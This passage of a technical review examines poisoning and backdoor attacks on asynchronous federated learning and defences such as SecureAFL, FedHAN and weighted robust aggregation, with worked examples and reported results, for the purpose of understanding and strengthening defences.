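The attack does much more damage when the attacker knows the type of defence. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to stay within both the loss and the distance limits, which restrict how harmful its models can be. An attacker that knows the server checks only one of these can ignore the other. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced the model to random guessing under five of the eight defences. AFLGuard performed best there, but accuracy still fell by 38.4 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by between 23 and 28 points under norm clipping, AFLGuard and Sageflow, and by about 65 or more under the other five defences.

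A further test on Fashion-MNIST confirmed that the two limits hide the attack. PoiSAFL did almost no harm under LFR, Efilter or Sageflow when the part that keeps the loss low was removed, and little harm under AFLGuard when the distance limit was removed. A server that combines a strict check of each kind would force the attacker to respect both limits. Keeping the choice of defence secret also helps the operator somewhat, but it would be risky to rely on that secrecy.

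### How realistic the attacker is

The speed assumption is plausible if the attacker runs fake participants on powerful computers, or does the work centrally and uses hijacked phones only to send the results. It is much less plausible if every participant is a known hospital or company with similar equipment, because the attacker then has little speed to gain. Reporting in every round, faster than any phone could, may also expose the attacker.

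Pang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can observe how often every participant takes part and so work out the highest staleness in the system. A real server does not have to reveal this. For convenience, they place at least one malicious participant among the fastest devices, though they note that other participants could supply the same information.

With these training times, attackers who report every round supply a larger share of each batch than the headline figure of 20 percent suggests, though it is unclear whether anyone could control even that many participants in a large network. They make up half of each batch once they are about 29 percent of participants, and would supply more than 60 percent of it at 40 percent, the highest share Pang and colleagues tested. PoiSAFL wrecked the model under every defence tested at 40 percent, but a defence that trusts the majority of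 a batch could not be expected to work when most of the batch comes from attackers. Label flipping, LIE and Grad still did little harm at 40 percent under AFLGuard, LFR and Sageflow, probably because those defences rely on the server's data instead of on a majority.

Many earlier tests gave attackers no such advantage. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the server picks a participant at random in each round and gives it a randomly chosen old version of the model, a setup they say follows the tests of Zeno++ and AFLGuard. A fifth of the participants then supplies about a fifth of the updates, however fast their devices are. AFLGuard's good results in such tests therefore don't show that it can withstand attackers who are faster than everyone else.

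### The defences that Pang and colleagues left out

Pang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give semi-asynchronous systems "a false sense of security". Their tests support this for the eight defences they tried, which did not include Kardam, BASGD, Zeno++, AsyncFilter or Catalyst. They also write that nobody had designed a defence for semi-asynchronous training, but 吴, 汪 and colleagues had introduced one, SAFLD, a year earlier in *面向半异步联邦学习的防御投毒攻击方法研究* (2024). SAFLD predicts each participant's late updates from earlier ones and removes participants whose actual updates do not match. *FedHAN* (2025) introduced another defence in the same year as PoiSAFL.

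These omissions matter because some of the missing methods target the advantages that PoiSAFL exploits. Kardam limits how often one participant's updates count, and BASGD gives a participant no extra votes for reporting more often. None of the eight tested defences limits fast reporters across rounds in this way. Kardam and BASGD fail against other subtle attacks, so they might well fail here too, but testing them would show how much PoiSAFL depends on speed.

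Catalyst would make it much harder for poisoned models to pass for late ones, because it compares only models trained from the same version. To tolerate 12 attackers, it would wait for 25 fresh updates from different participants. If the attackers were always among the first to report, they would supply 12 of the 25, a larger share than in PoiSAFL's own tests but still a minority. Catalyst's ability to catch them would depend on how much their models differ in direction from the honest ones, and PoiSAFL's two limits do not determine that.

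Kang and Li's AsyncFilter also judges updates by their staleness, so it would compare PoiSAFL's models with other fresh ones. Only about seven honest participants are fast enough to be in that group, so the 12 attackers would outnumber them. AsyncFilter's running estimate might help if it had built up over 100 honest rounds before the attack began, but it would help much less against attackers who were there from the start.

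Sageflow's original design also groups models by lateness. Pang and colleagues describe their version as an entropy filter followed by weighting by loss, and don't mention the groups. If they left the groups out, their results understate what the full method can do, though the attackers would again be the majority in the freshest group.

Later work has not closed this gap. Pang and colleagues published their code, but Gao and colleagues' 2026 comparison of ten attacks leaves out PoiSAFL and lists it as a defence instead.

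### Limiting the attack without shutting out late participants

Pang and colleagues suggest comparing parts of models instead of whole models, but they warn that this may reject honest late models. They also suggest that the server randomly pick a few models from each level of staleness. If it picked one from each of the six levels in their main tests, the attackers' share would fall from 39 to about 11 percent, because all the attackers are at the freshest level. The server would also discard about four fifths of the models it received, and Pang and colleagues expect accuracy to suffer when nobody is attacking. C would benefit, since a participant who is alone at its level is always picked. Attackers could respond by spreading their reports over levels with few honest participants.

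Lowering the staleness limit is simpler and reduces the attacker's reach, but it would harm participants with poor connections. In the one-parameter example, cutting the limit from eight versions to two reduces that reach from 5.2 to 0.27, but it also makes the server reject C's work. No honest participant was more than nine rounds late, so the tests do not show how a much longer absence would affect the attack.

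A server could avoid much of this conflict by tying its tolerance to each model's actual staleness. C's 2.5 is normal for a model trained from version 0, while 3.8 is far outside the normal range for one trained from version 8. Because the server tracks which version it sent to each client, it can tell the two apart if it has a reliable estimate of what fresh honest models look like. An attacker would then have to actually delay its model to get the same leeway as C, and the staleness discount would reduce its weight just as it reduces C's.

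## Estimating the updates that have not arrived: SecureAFL and FedHAN

The server needs a batch of updates to take a median, and the methods described so far all make it wait for one. SecureAFL, proposed by Gao and colleagues in 2026, avoids this wait. Each time a participant reports, the server estimates what all the others would have sent and takes the median of the real update and the estimates. FedHAN, from 2025, waits for a batch, but its server fills gaps in the batch from stored updates and uses estimates to rebuild the model after an attack. In both systems, a participant can keep influencing the model while offline.

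### How SecureAFL makes a batch from one arrival

The server stores each participant's last update and the version of the model it came from. When a participant reports, the server does the following:

1. It computes the participant's own-history ratio, the measure that later work took from Kardam. The update passes if its ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the ratios recorded so far.
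2. It estimates the current update of every other participant: estimate = last update + H × (current model − model that participant last trained from).
3. For each parameter, it takes the median of the estimates and, if it passed, the new update.
4. It moves the model by the result and sends the new version to the participant that reported.

H is the curvature, which measures how fast a participant's gradient changes as the model's parameters change. With one parameter, it is a single number. If the gradient goes from −10 to −7.5 as the parameter goes from 0 to 2.5, the curvature is 2.5/2.5 = 1.

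A real model needs one such number for every pair of parameters, or nearly 20 billion for a small network with 140,000 parameters. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, avoids storing them all. It uses a few recent changes in the model (three in SecureAFL), and the change in the gradient that accompanied each, to estimate how the gradient should change with the latest change in the model.

Even if everyone is honest, the filter rejects roughly a fifth of all updates. The server can still update the model by taking the median of the estimates alone. Oddly, that median takes into account participants who sent nothing, but not a participant whose update was rejected.

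### A median with five participants

Suppose the parameter is at 9, the best value is about 10, and A has just reported. B, C and D are honest but have not reported yet, and the fifth participant is an attacker who always sends +50.

| Participant | Last update | Parameter at that time | Value in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reporting now | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| B | −1.43 | 8.67 | −1.43 + 1 × 0.33 = −1.1 |
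| C, long offline | −10 | 0 | −10 + 1 × 9 = −1 |
| D | −2.27 | 7.63 | −2.27 + 1 × 1.37 = −0.9 |
| Attacker | +50 | 8.67 | +50 + 0 × 0.33 = +50 |

The median is −1, so at a learning rate of 0.25 the parameter moves to 9.25, as it should. The attacker's gradient never changes, so the attacker's estimated curvature is zero and the estimated update stays at +50. If the attacker reports next and sends +50 again, the ratio is also zero and the update passes the filter, but it still does not shift the median.

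The server also estimates updates for absent attackers, because it does not know which participants are attackers. Attackers therefore account for the same share of the median's inputs at every step, however often they report. They gain no advantage by reporting faster, but a fake participant still counts toward the median after it stops reporting.

Honest participants must outnumber attackers by at least two. Suppose D is also malicious and sends +50. With A's update included, the median is −1 and the model is safe. But if the filter rejects A's update, the server has only −1.1, −1, +50 and +50. The median is then the average of the middle two, 24.5, and the parameter drops to 2.9. The proof therefore requires fewer than (n − 1)/2 attackers, where n is the number of participants.

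### The convergence bound

Gao and colleagues bound the average squared length of the true gradient, which is close to zero when training has settled. Over T steps,

average squared gradient ≤ 4 × (initial loss − lowest possible loss)/(ηT) + 4E²

E² ≤ C × (ζ² + ε² + σ² + L²η²τ²G²)

The first term shrinks as training continues. E² covers the errors that more training does not remove by itself, and C is a constant. Its parts are:

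- ζ², how much honest participants' gradients differ because their data differ;
- ε², the mean squared error of the estimates;
- σ², the random noise in the one real update;
- L²η²τ²G², the effect of delay, where L limits how fast gradients change, η is the learning rate, τ is the maximum delay and G limits the length of the updates.

Doubling the maximum delay quadruples the last part, and halving the learning rate cancels that increase. Delay matters here because the server corrects the updates of absent participants but not the one that arrives. If C delivers its old −10 in the example, the server uses −10 when it computes the median. At the next step, it treats the same −10 as C's last update and corrects it to about −1. Correcting the update on arrival seems like an easy improvement, though it would add some estimation error.

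Unlike AFLGuard's theorem, this one does not require the loss to form a single valley, so it can apply to neural networks. But it assumes limits that the algorithm does not enforce, such as the limit G on the length of every update in the median. The server shortens overlong updates only at the first step, and the ratio filter lets through an enormous vector if the attacker keeps repeating it. That vector would probably still have little effect on the median, so this is a gap in the proof more than in the defence.

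### How accurate the estimates are

The proof also assumes that the estimation error stays below some limit. Gao and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST by dividing the length of the error by the length of the true update. This ratio fell from 0.81 in steps 200 to 300 to 0.59 from step 700 onwards. The estimates are rough, since an estimate of zero would score 1, but the later ones point in broadly the right direction, because an error of 0.59 means an angle of at most 36 degrees from the true update.

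Part of the inaccuracy may come from how the server measures curvature. The method goes back to *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which repairs poisoned models. In FedRecover, the server begins with several rounds in which every participant sends a real update, and it adds only real updates to the records that L-BFGS uses. SecureAFL has no such warm-up, and the recorded gradient changes in its formulas are estimates, which add no new information about a participant's data. The paper also does not specify what the server should do about participants who have never reported.

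### The 2026 comparison of defences

Gao and colleagues compared SecureAFL with seven other methods on five datasets. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of the 50 participants were malicious, and updates were up to 10 versions old. The defences that need trusted data used 100 examples drawn evenly from the participants' data.

One of the seven methods was AsyncDefender, which Bai, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It gives more weight to updates whose direction more closely matches that of the global model. Gao and colleagues object that an attacker can design harmful updates with a matching direction.

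Five of the ten attacks were backdoors, including Neurotoxin, which hides its backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes. The table below shows the percentage of test images the model got wrong. The last column, for Neurotoxin, also shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | No attack | Min-Max | Adaptive attack | Neurotoxin: error / backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
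| No defence | 22 | 84 | 86 | 56 / 88 |
| Kardam | 25 | 82 | 87 | 71 / 71 |
| BASGD | 29 | 88 | 89 | 70 / 56 |
| Sageflow | 28 | 85 | 81 | 79 / 92 |
| Zeno++ | 23 | 34 | 32 | 43 / 37 |
| AFLGuard | 25 | 39 | 37 | 45 / 32 |
| AsyncDefender | 26 | 55 | 66 | 52 / 40 |
| SecureAFL | 23 | 32 | 35 | 26 / 7 |

SecureAFL's clearest advantage is against backdoors. On CIFAR-10, none of the five backdoor attacks succeeded more than 10 percent of the time against it, while against every other defence at least one succeeded more than 30 percent. SecureAFL was only slightly better than Zeno++ against the Min-Max attack and worse against the adaptive attack, where its error was 35 percent and Zeno++'s was 32. The standard deviation between runs was as high as three percentage points, so neither gap is good evidence of a real difference.

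The adaptive attack may also have been weaker against Zeno++ than against SecureAFL. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the server uses SecureAFL and designs its updates accordingly, but they don't mention adapting the attack to the other defences. Zeno++ did far worse in AFLGuard's tests, where the attacker knew each defence's acceptance rule.

SecureAFL's lead varied on the other datasets. The Udacity data come from self-driving cars; the model predicts the steering angle, and ten participants represented ten car companies. SecureAFL's error barely changed under any of the four attacks, while training with Zeno++ failed completely under three of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, AFLGuard beat SecureAFL or came within four percentage points of it in all but two tests.

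Gao and colleagues then varied the conditions on Fashion-MNIST. SecureAFL kept the lowest error of the methods they compared when 40 percent of participants were malicious. It also stayed stable with updates up to 50 versions old and with much more uneven data, which badly hurt Zeno++ and AFLGuard. Its stability on uneven data is some evidence against Shen and colleagues' view that differing data undermine defences that, like SecureAFL, rely on a participant's updates being consistent over time.

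SecureAFL's evaluation omits some of the hardest tests. Its ten attacks include neither LIE nor PoiSAFL, which the paper mistakes for a defence. Its comparison also leaves out AsyncFilter, Catalyst and FedHAN.

### Which parts of SecureAFL do the work

To see what each part contributes, Gao and colleagues removed them one at a time on Fashion-MNIST. The figures are again error percentages.

| Version | No attack | Min-Max | Adaptive attack |
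|---|---|---|---|
| Full SecureAFL | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Mean instead of median | 12 | 35 | 35 |
| No estimates, only the filter | 17 | 87 | 90 |
| No filter | 16 | 90 | 90 |
| Estimates only, ignoring every new update | 41 | 45 | 63 |

The filter alone fails, as it did in Kardam. Without the filter, the model did no better than random guessing. This is harder to explain, because in any one step the filter removes at most one of the 50 values used to compute the median, and one value should hardly matter.

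A likely explanation is that the server also leaves rejected updates out of its records, so that they do not return as estimates in later steps. The paper does not say this, and its wording suggests that the server stores every update it receives. If so, the filter would keep a bad update out for only one step. Anyone building SecureAFL from the paper would need to settle this point first, because the defence seems to depend on it.

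The exact threshold matters less. Lowering it from the 80th percentile to the 40th, which rejects far more updates, raised the error from 15 to 22 percent under the Min-Max attack and by only one percentage point without an attack.

### What estimation costs the server

For each participant, the server has to store several vectors, each as long as the model. This took less than half a gigabyte in Gao and colleagues' tests, but storage grows with the number of participants and the size of the model. For 1,000 participants and a billion-parameter model, the curvature records alone would take about 12 terabytes.

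The server also has to redo nearly all the estimates after every arrival. With 50 participants and the network of 140,000 parameters, this took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.02 for undefended training. With 300 participants, it took 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.04. This adds little time for a small network, and the participants do no extra work.

The method also reduces privacy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the server learns more about each participant, because it tracks how that participant's gradient would change over time. They suggest adding noise or using secure aggregation, but ordinary secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that the server needs for its estimates.

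### What happens to a participant who stays away

SecureAFL is more lenient about absence than any staleness discount, because C's last update keeps its full weight in every step, however old it is. When C reconnects, its new update will normally pass the filter, since its gradient and the model have both changed a great deal and the ratio between the two changes stays normal. C then receives the current model and continues training.

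C's vote becomes less accurate with time. If the server estimates the curvature as 0.8 instead of 1, its estimate of B's update changes from −1.1 to −1.17, but its estimate of C's changes from −1 to −2.8. The error is larger for C because the model has moved much further since C last reported. The server also cannot know whether C's data have changed since then.

The tests give some indirect evidence on long gaps between a participant's updates. The server picked participants at random, so a typical absent participant had last reported about 50 steps earlier when there were 50 participants, and about 300 steps earlier when there were 300. Gao and colleagues found almost the same error in both cases. But no participant was away much longer than the others or left for good. SecureAFL has no rule for removing participants who never come back, so in a network of phones where people come and go,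 old estimates could eventually outnumber recent ones.

C can also have a vote but little influence. If its data is unusual, the median will usually exclude its value, whether C is online or not. And if the operator pays by the number of reports, C earns nothing for the steps in which the server uses an estimate built from C's work.

### FedHAN: filling in partial updates

FedHAN also accommodates devices that are too weak to train the whole model. Each participant trains 20, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the parameters, depending on its device. The server changes the model once K updates have arrived.

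The server first completes each partial update with the participant's own earlier values for the parameters it did not train this round. A new value that is τ versions old gets a weight of 0.9^τ. A reused value loses a tenth of its weight each round, and the server multiplies that weight by a further 0.2, so a reused value one round old counts for 0.18, compared with 1 for a fresh one.

Next, the server adds stored updates from participants who did not report, at a fifth of the strength, if they point in nearly the same direction as the average of the new updates. This helps to keep absent participants represented, but only those whose stored updates are similar to that average. Unlike SecureAFL, FedHAN does not correct stored updates for how far the model has since moved.

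In training without attacks, FedHAN beat two other asynchronous methods, TWAFL and SASGD. With 1,000 participants, of whom 20 reported per round, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 44 and 47 percent, against 34 to 41 percent for TWAFL and 22 to 32 percent for SASGD. An earlier version of *FedHAN* gives results for rounds with only ten reports. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by two to four percentage points where most participants trained half the model, and by 10 or 11 where most trained only a fifth of it. Stored values are evidently a poor substitute for new ones when few participants report and each trains little of the model.

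### Detecting deviations

FedHAN's server gives each participant a suspicion score equal to the distance between its completed update and the step the whole system took from the same version of the model. Because both start from the same version, lateness alone does not raise the score. In the one-parameter example, C's late −10 came from version 0, where the system's step was also about −10, so C scores close to zero. An attacker who sends +50 from version 8 scores about 51.

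The server then runs DBSCAN on the scores, which finds dense groups of points and marks any points outside them. If all the scores form one group, the server removes nobody, whereas AsyncFilter always discards someone. Otherwise, the server divides the scores into two clusters and removes the participants in the cluster with the higher scores. A single clinic with very unusual data could still trigger a removal.

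The detection tests used 50 participants, ten of them malicious. FedHAN classified every participant correctly under the Trim attack, an untargeted attack designed against the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, it classified 87 percent correctly under a backdoor attack and 82 percent under label flipping, compared with 75 percent for FLDetector in both cases. The paper's headline figure, a 12 percent gain in detection accuracy, matches its largest gain over FLDetector, but the gain under the Trim attack was four or five percentage points.

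FedHAN's rate of false accusations is less certain, because the table and text in *FedHAN* swap the labels for honest participants accused and attackers missed. By the table's labels, the server accused 31 percent of honest participants and missed 14 percent of attackers for label flipping on CIFAR-10.

The text's version is more plausible. If the table's labels were right, FoolsGold, a rival detector, would have flagged 83 percent of honest participants as attackers in one test and still classified 63 percent of all participants correctly, which is impossible when 80 percent of them are honest. FedHAN therefore probably flagged 14 percent of honest participants and missed 31 percent of attackers. Both error rates are too high for a system that would ban participants or withhold their pay on this evidence alone.

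### Repairing a poisoned model

Removing an attacker does not undo the damage already in the model. The simplest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the attacker, but this makes every honest participant repeat all its work. Cao and colleagues were the first to systematically study ways to recover with less work.

In FedRecover, the server restarts from a new model and replays the training. In most rounds, it reuses the remaining participants' stored updates instead of asking for new ones, and corrects them for the difference between the old model and the new. Suppose A computed −6.5 when an attacker had pushed the parameter down to 3.5, and the repaired model is at 8.5 at the same point in the replay. The corrected update is −6.5 + 5 = −1.5, which moves the parameter to 8.9. Without the correction, the stored update would move it past the target to 10.1.

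The server keeps errors from building up by requesting real updates in the first rounds, at regular intervals after that, in the last few rounds, and whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1 percent and left the model with a 7 percent error rate, the same as complete retraining. It also saved participants 88 percent of the work of retraining on average.

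FedHAN's recovery uses the same correction but goes back only a set number of rounds, to a model it assumes to be clean. This takes less storage and computation than replaying everything, but it is riskier. Detection may take many rounds, and if the attack began before the point FedHAN returns to, it rebuilds from a poisoned model. Cao and colleagues start from a new model because the server does not know when an attack began.

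The tests of FedHAN's recovery do not settle how serious this is, because the researchers ran detection at round 50 and compared the results at round 60. The backdoor still worked about 12.7 percent of the time after recovery. With 40 percent of participants malicious, accuracy on the digits dropped by 12.8 percent. FedHAN did better than two other recovery methods, FedEraser and Crab, but the paper does not compare it with FedRecover.

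Attackers can also target the recovery itself. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces BadUnlearn, an attack in which undetected attackers wait for the server to request real updates, then send ones that pull the new model back towards the poisoned one. The paper's defence, UnlearnGuard, compares each estimate with the participant's updates from recent rounds of the original training. If the estimate is further from those updates than they are from each other, the server requests a real update. Wang and colleagues report that UnlearnGuard withstood BadUnlearn in tests on handwritten digits, but their theorem assumes that the server has already found every attacker, whereas BadUnlearn relies on some remaining undetected.

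The same tests show why stored updates need correcting. When the server rebuilt the digit model from them without correction or new reports, the error was 85 to 90 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent for complete retraining.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs much less history, keeping only a short window of the malicious participants' updates. The server uses a substitute dataset to compute updates that cancel the malicious directions, applies them for a few rounds, and then lets honest participants continue training. On three datasets, this came close to complete retraining in far fewer rounds and reduced backdoor success to nearly zero. However, the server must have suitable data, which brings back the dispute over trusted datasets.

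Recovery is hard on participants with poor connections. FedRecover, UnlearnGuard and FedHAN all need real updates at certain moments, which an offline participant cannot supply. The server must then wait, leave that participant out, or rely on increasingly inaccurate estimates. If C is away when FedHAN rolls the model back, C may return with an update computed from a version the server has discarded, and the FedHAN paper gives no rule for that case. Even without a rollback, an update that arrives 50 versions late keeps only half a percent of its weight in FedHAN. C is unlikely to look like an attacker, but it loses most of the work it did before the gap.

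## Counting updates instead of participants: weighted robust aggregation

The proofs for Kardam and SecureAFL assume a limit on the attackers' share of the participants. Dahan and Levy argue that counting updates makes more sense in asynchronous training, because a fast participant changes the model more often than a slow one. If eight honest participants each send one update an hour and two attackers each send four, the attackers are 20 percent of the participants but send half of the updates.

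In synchronous training, the attackers' share of participants equals their share of updates, because every participant sends one update per round. In asynchronous training the two shares can differ widely, as they did in the tests of PoiSAFL's fast attackers. Dahan and Levy's theory covers attackers who send less than half of the updates, so the example falls just outside it.

### A median weighted by reports

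Dahan and Levy's server updates the model each time a report arrives and needs neither a buffer nor trusted data. It stores each participant's latest report and counts how many reports that participant has sent. At each step it combines all the stored reports, weighting each by its sender's count.

It can do this in two ways. The weighted geometric median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the reports. The weighted coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each parameter and takes the first one at which the running total of the weights passes half. In the one-parameter model, with the parameter at 9 and its best value at 10, the stored reports might look like this:

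| Participant | Latest report | Reports sent | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, long offline | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1.1 | 5 | 6 |
| A | −1 | 6 | 12 |
| D | −0.9 | 4 | 16 |
| Attacker | +50 | 4 | 20 |

The running total passes 10 at A, so the weighted median is −1.

Dahan and Levy call a rule weighted robust if its result stays close to the weighted average of the honest reports, which here is −1.57. The expected squared distance between the two may be at most c times the honest reports' own weighted spread around that average. For both medians, with λ as the attackers' share of updates,

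c = (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))²

This is the same as dividing the number of honest updates by the difference between the numbers of honest and malicious updates, then squaring the result. With eight honest updates and two from attackers, c is (8/6)², or 1.78.

A median relies on the middle of the reports and wastes much of what the others contain. Even with no attackers, c is 1. Dahan and Levy therefore add a trimming step. The server starts from the median, keeps the reports nearest to it until they make up 1 − λ of the total weight, and averages those. In the table λ is 0.2, so the server keeps 16 of the 20 units of weight. It drops the +50 and gets −1.57, exactly the honest average. (The median's −1 is nearer the true gradient, but only because C's report is out of date, a problem that another part of the method addresses.)

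The next table returns to the eight honest participants who send one update an hour each, and varies the speed of the two attackers.

| Reports from each attacker | Attackers' share of updates | Factor c, median | Factor c, with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 an hour | 20% | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| 2 an hour | 33% | 4 | 1.33 |
| 8 every three hours | 40% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 4 an hour | 50% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

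The last column uses the formula in Dahan and Levy's summary, which multiplies the median's factor by λ and leaves out a constant. The bound they prove is 60λ(1 + c), where c is the median's factor. This bound is 33 at a share of 20 percent and 240 at 40 percent, and it is lower than the median's own bound only when attackers send less than about 0.8 percent of the updates. Trimming may well do better in practice than this worst case, but the proof does not show that it helps at the shares in the table. The operator also has to choose λ without knowing who is malicious.

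### Double momentum

The method keeps two running averages, one of the models and one of the gradients, hence its name. The server sends participants an average of all the model versions so far, with more weight on later ones. This average moves more slowly as training continues, so reports take longer to go out of date. Over 50 missed steps, it can shift by at most 0.2 × D at step 1,000 and 0.02 × D at step 10,000, where D is the width of the region in which the model may move.

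Each participant averages its own gradients and corrects the old ones for the model's movement:

new report = gradient at the new model + (1 − 1/s) × (previous report − gradient at the old model)

Here s is the number of reports the participant has made, including this one, and both gradients use the same fresh sample of data. Suppose C first reported −10 when the parameter was 0 and reports again when it is 9. C's new sample is slightly unusual, giving −0.8 instead of −1 at the new model and −9.8 instead of −10 at the old one. C's second report is −0.8 + ½ × (−10 + 9.8) = −0.9. The correction has adjusted the old report to the new model and halved the sampling error. BASGDm's ordinary momentum has no such correction. However, the correction requires C to keep the old model and compute two gradients for each report.

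The aggregation uses weights because a participant's expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/s, so someone who has reported 100 times has a much more accurate estimate than someone who has reported once.

While C is away, its last report stays in the calculation at full weight, and C's share of the total falls only as others report. If C returns with work it finished before the gap, the server accepts that work without a discount or a check, and C's next report corrects it. The drawback of this long memory is that an attacker who hijacks a device after months of honest service inherits all the weight the device has built up, while an honest newcomer starts with almost none.

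### What "optimal" means here

After T updates from m participants, the slowest-shrinking part of the error bound is proportional to

D × σ × √(1 + c·m) / √T

where σ measures the noise in the gradients. If there are no attackers and the server uses trimming, c is zero, and the bound matches the best possible rate for ordinary asynchronous training. With the plain median c would be 1, which makes the bound ten times as large for 100 participants. The bound tends to zero as T grows, even under attack, and does not depend on the number of parameters in the model. Dahan and Levy were the first to prove this for asynchronous training with Byzantine participants.

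The theorem requires the loss to be convex, which rules out neural networks. It also requires all honest participants to draw their data from the same distribution, which rules out the clinic with unusual patients.

Participants may be slow, but each one's longest delay must be at most K times its shortest, and part of σ grows in proportion to K. If C usually reports after 10 steps but once takes 1,000, K is at least 100. That part of the bound is then 100 times as large as with perfectly regular delays, and offsetting the increase takes 10,000 times as many updates. The theorem still applies after a long absence, but its guarantee is very weak.

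The attackers' share must also stay below λ at every point in training. A burst of malicious reports at the start would break this condition. A later burst matters less, since 1,000 malicious reports after 10,000 honest ones make up only 9 percent of the total.

### The experiments favoured counting updates

Dahan and Levy trained small neural networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and plotted the results, averaged over three runs. To compare weighted and unweighted medians, they made 8 of 17 participants malicious and had a few participants report far more often than the rest. Models trained with the weighted medians were consistently more accurate under label flipping and sign flipping.

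But the attackers in these tests were slow. They made up 47 percent of the participants and sent only 30 or 40 percent of the updates, so weighting by updates reduced their influence. In the example of the two fast attackers, it would instead raise their share of the vote from 20 to 50 percent. Some of the tests on digits included a very fast attacker, but those compared other parts of the method. Counting updates is safer than SecureAFL's rule of one vote per participant against many slow fake participants, but it would be less safe against a few fast devices.

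Trimming improved the weighted medians under several of the attacks. Double momentum did about as well as ordinary momentum, and both generally beat plain gradients. These runs used a constant of 0.25 where the theorem requires 1/s, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the version tested.

### One fixed step per report

Paul, Roy and colleagues (May 2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, proposed limiting the influence of any single report. In their method, FAR-SIGN, the server asks a participant for a single number, the rate at which the error rises in a given direction, such as along one parameter. The participant can work it out from the gradient or by measuring the error at two nearby points.

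The server keeps a running average of each participant's answers for each direction. When the participant reports again, the server moves the model one fixed step downhill, using only the sign of that average, and then adds the new answer to the average. An attacker's +50 therefore moves the parameter no further than an honest −1. If four honest participants and one attacker each report once, the parameter takes four steps up and one down.

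Paul and colleagues proved that the model converges to a point where the gradient is zero, even if the loss has many local minima. The gradient shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of updates. This is close to the best known rate without attackers. If every participant can report on every parameter, the result holds as long as fewer than half of the participants are attackers.

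That limit refers to participants because the analysis assumes that all of them are equally likely to report next. If two of ten send half of the reports, their steps can cancel everyone else's, so the model does not move. For uneven reporting, Paul and colleagues briefly suggest dividing each step by the participant's probability of reporting, but they did not test this. An attacker who reports four times as often as the others would then take steps a quarter as long as theirs, and the two attackers would again account for 20 percent of the total movement. Dahan and Levy's weighting does the reverse and gives frequent reporters more influence.

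In FAR-SIGN, C has no influence while it is away. When it returns, its old average sets the direction of its first step. If the parameter has passed 10 in the meantime, that step and the ones after it go the wrong way until enough new answers have changed the sign. Dividing by C's low probability of reporting would make these steps longer.

The tests used the digits and 51 participants, 12 of them malicious. Under four attacks, FAR-SIGN reached 85 percent accuracy in 35 to 120 seconds, while the fastest of six rivals took 446 to 604 seconds. FAR-SIGN also had the highest final accuracy except under LIE, where the median reached 86.6 percent against its 86.2. Much of the gap in speed arose because the rivals waited for 25 buffers to fill and rebuilt a gradient for all 79,510 parameters, whereas FAR-SIGN changed 64 parameters at a time. Every report was fresh and every participant was equally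 likely to send one, so the tests did not cover late reports or fast attackers.

### How large a share can attackers really get?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that the attacker shares in most experiments are unrealistic for large phone networks. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker share of 25 percent would mean 250 million phones. The paper puts the practical limit on that share at 0.1 percent for attackers who can only tamper with training data, and at 0.01 percent for those who break into devices and manipulate updates.

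Buying enough phones to make up even 0.01 percent of Gboard's users would cost $2.5 million at about $25 each, before paying any engineers. An attacker who already controlled that many phones could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing bank fraud. Someone who could control a double-digit percentage of users' phones, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably take over the server too.

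At these low shares, robust aggregation limited the loss of accuracy to at most one percentage point on all three datasets that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested. Simple norm clipping protected the model as well as rules that need more computation. With plain averaging, manipulated updates from 0.01 percent of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 76.4 percent on a set of shopping records. These losses make the researchers' claim that plain averaging is "highly robust" harder to accept.

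They attribute much of the protection to the random selection of participants in synchronous training. If the server picks 50 participants per round and 0.01 percent are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. An asynchronous server that accepts every report loses this protection. If honest phones report once a day and the attackers' phones report every nine seconds, the malicious 0.01 percent sends about half of the updates.

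The low estimates also don't apply to small groups. In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious member makes up 10 percent of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there because members sign contracts and have professionally maintained software. This argument is reasonable for break-ins but weaker for a member that cheats for its own benefit.

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues object that this work did not examine larger groups of attackers. They also state, wrongly, that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only model poisoning. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in synchronous training. The table gives average accuracy on handwritten digits under model poisoning, when participants report after every training step. DnC finds the direction in which updates differ most and removes the outliers. FLTrust weights updates by their similarity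 to one computed from trusted data.

| Defence | Similar data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| Norm clipping | 82.6 | 61.8 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data, but their results on CIFAR-10 are less bleak. In the same setting with uneven data, norm clipping reached 63.5 percent and the median 61.0, close to the 63.0 percent that all defences averaged without an attack. The benchmark does not establish what share of attackers is realistic, but it suggests that defences that need little computation are a poor choice for a group of organisations with different data, where one or two members can be a large share of the group.

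### Limiting how often participants report

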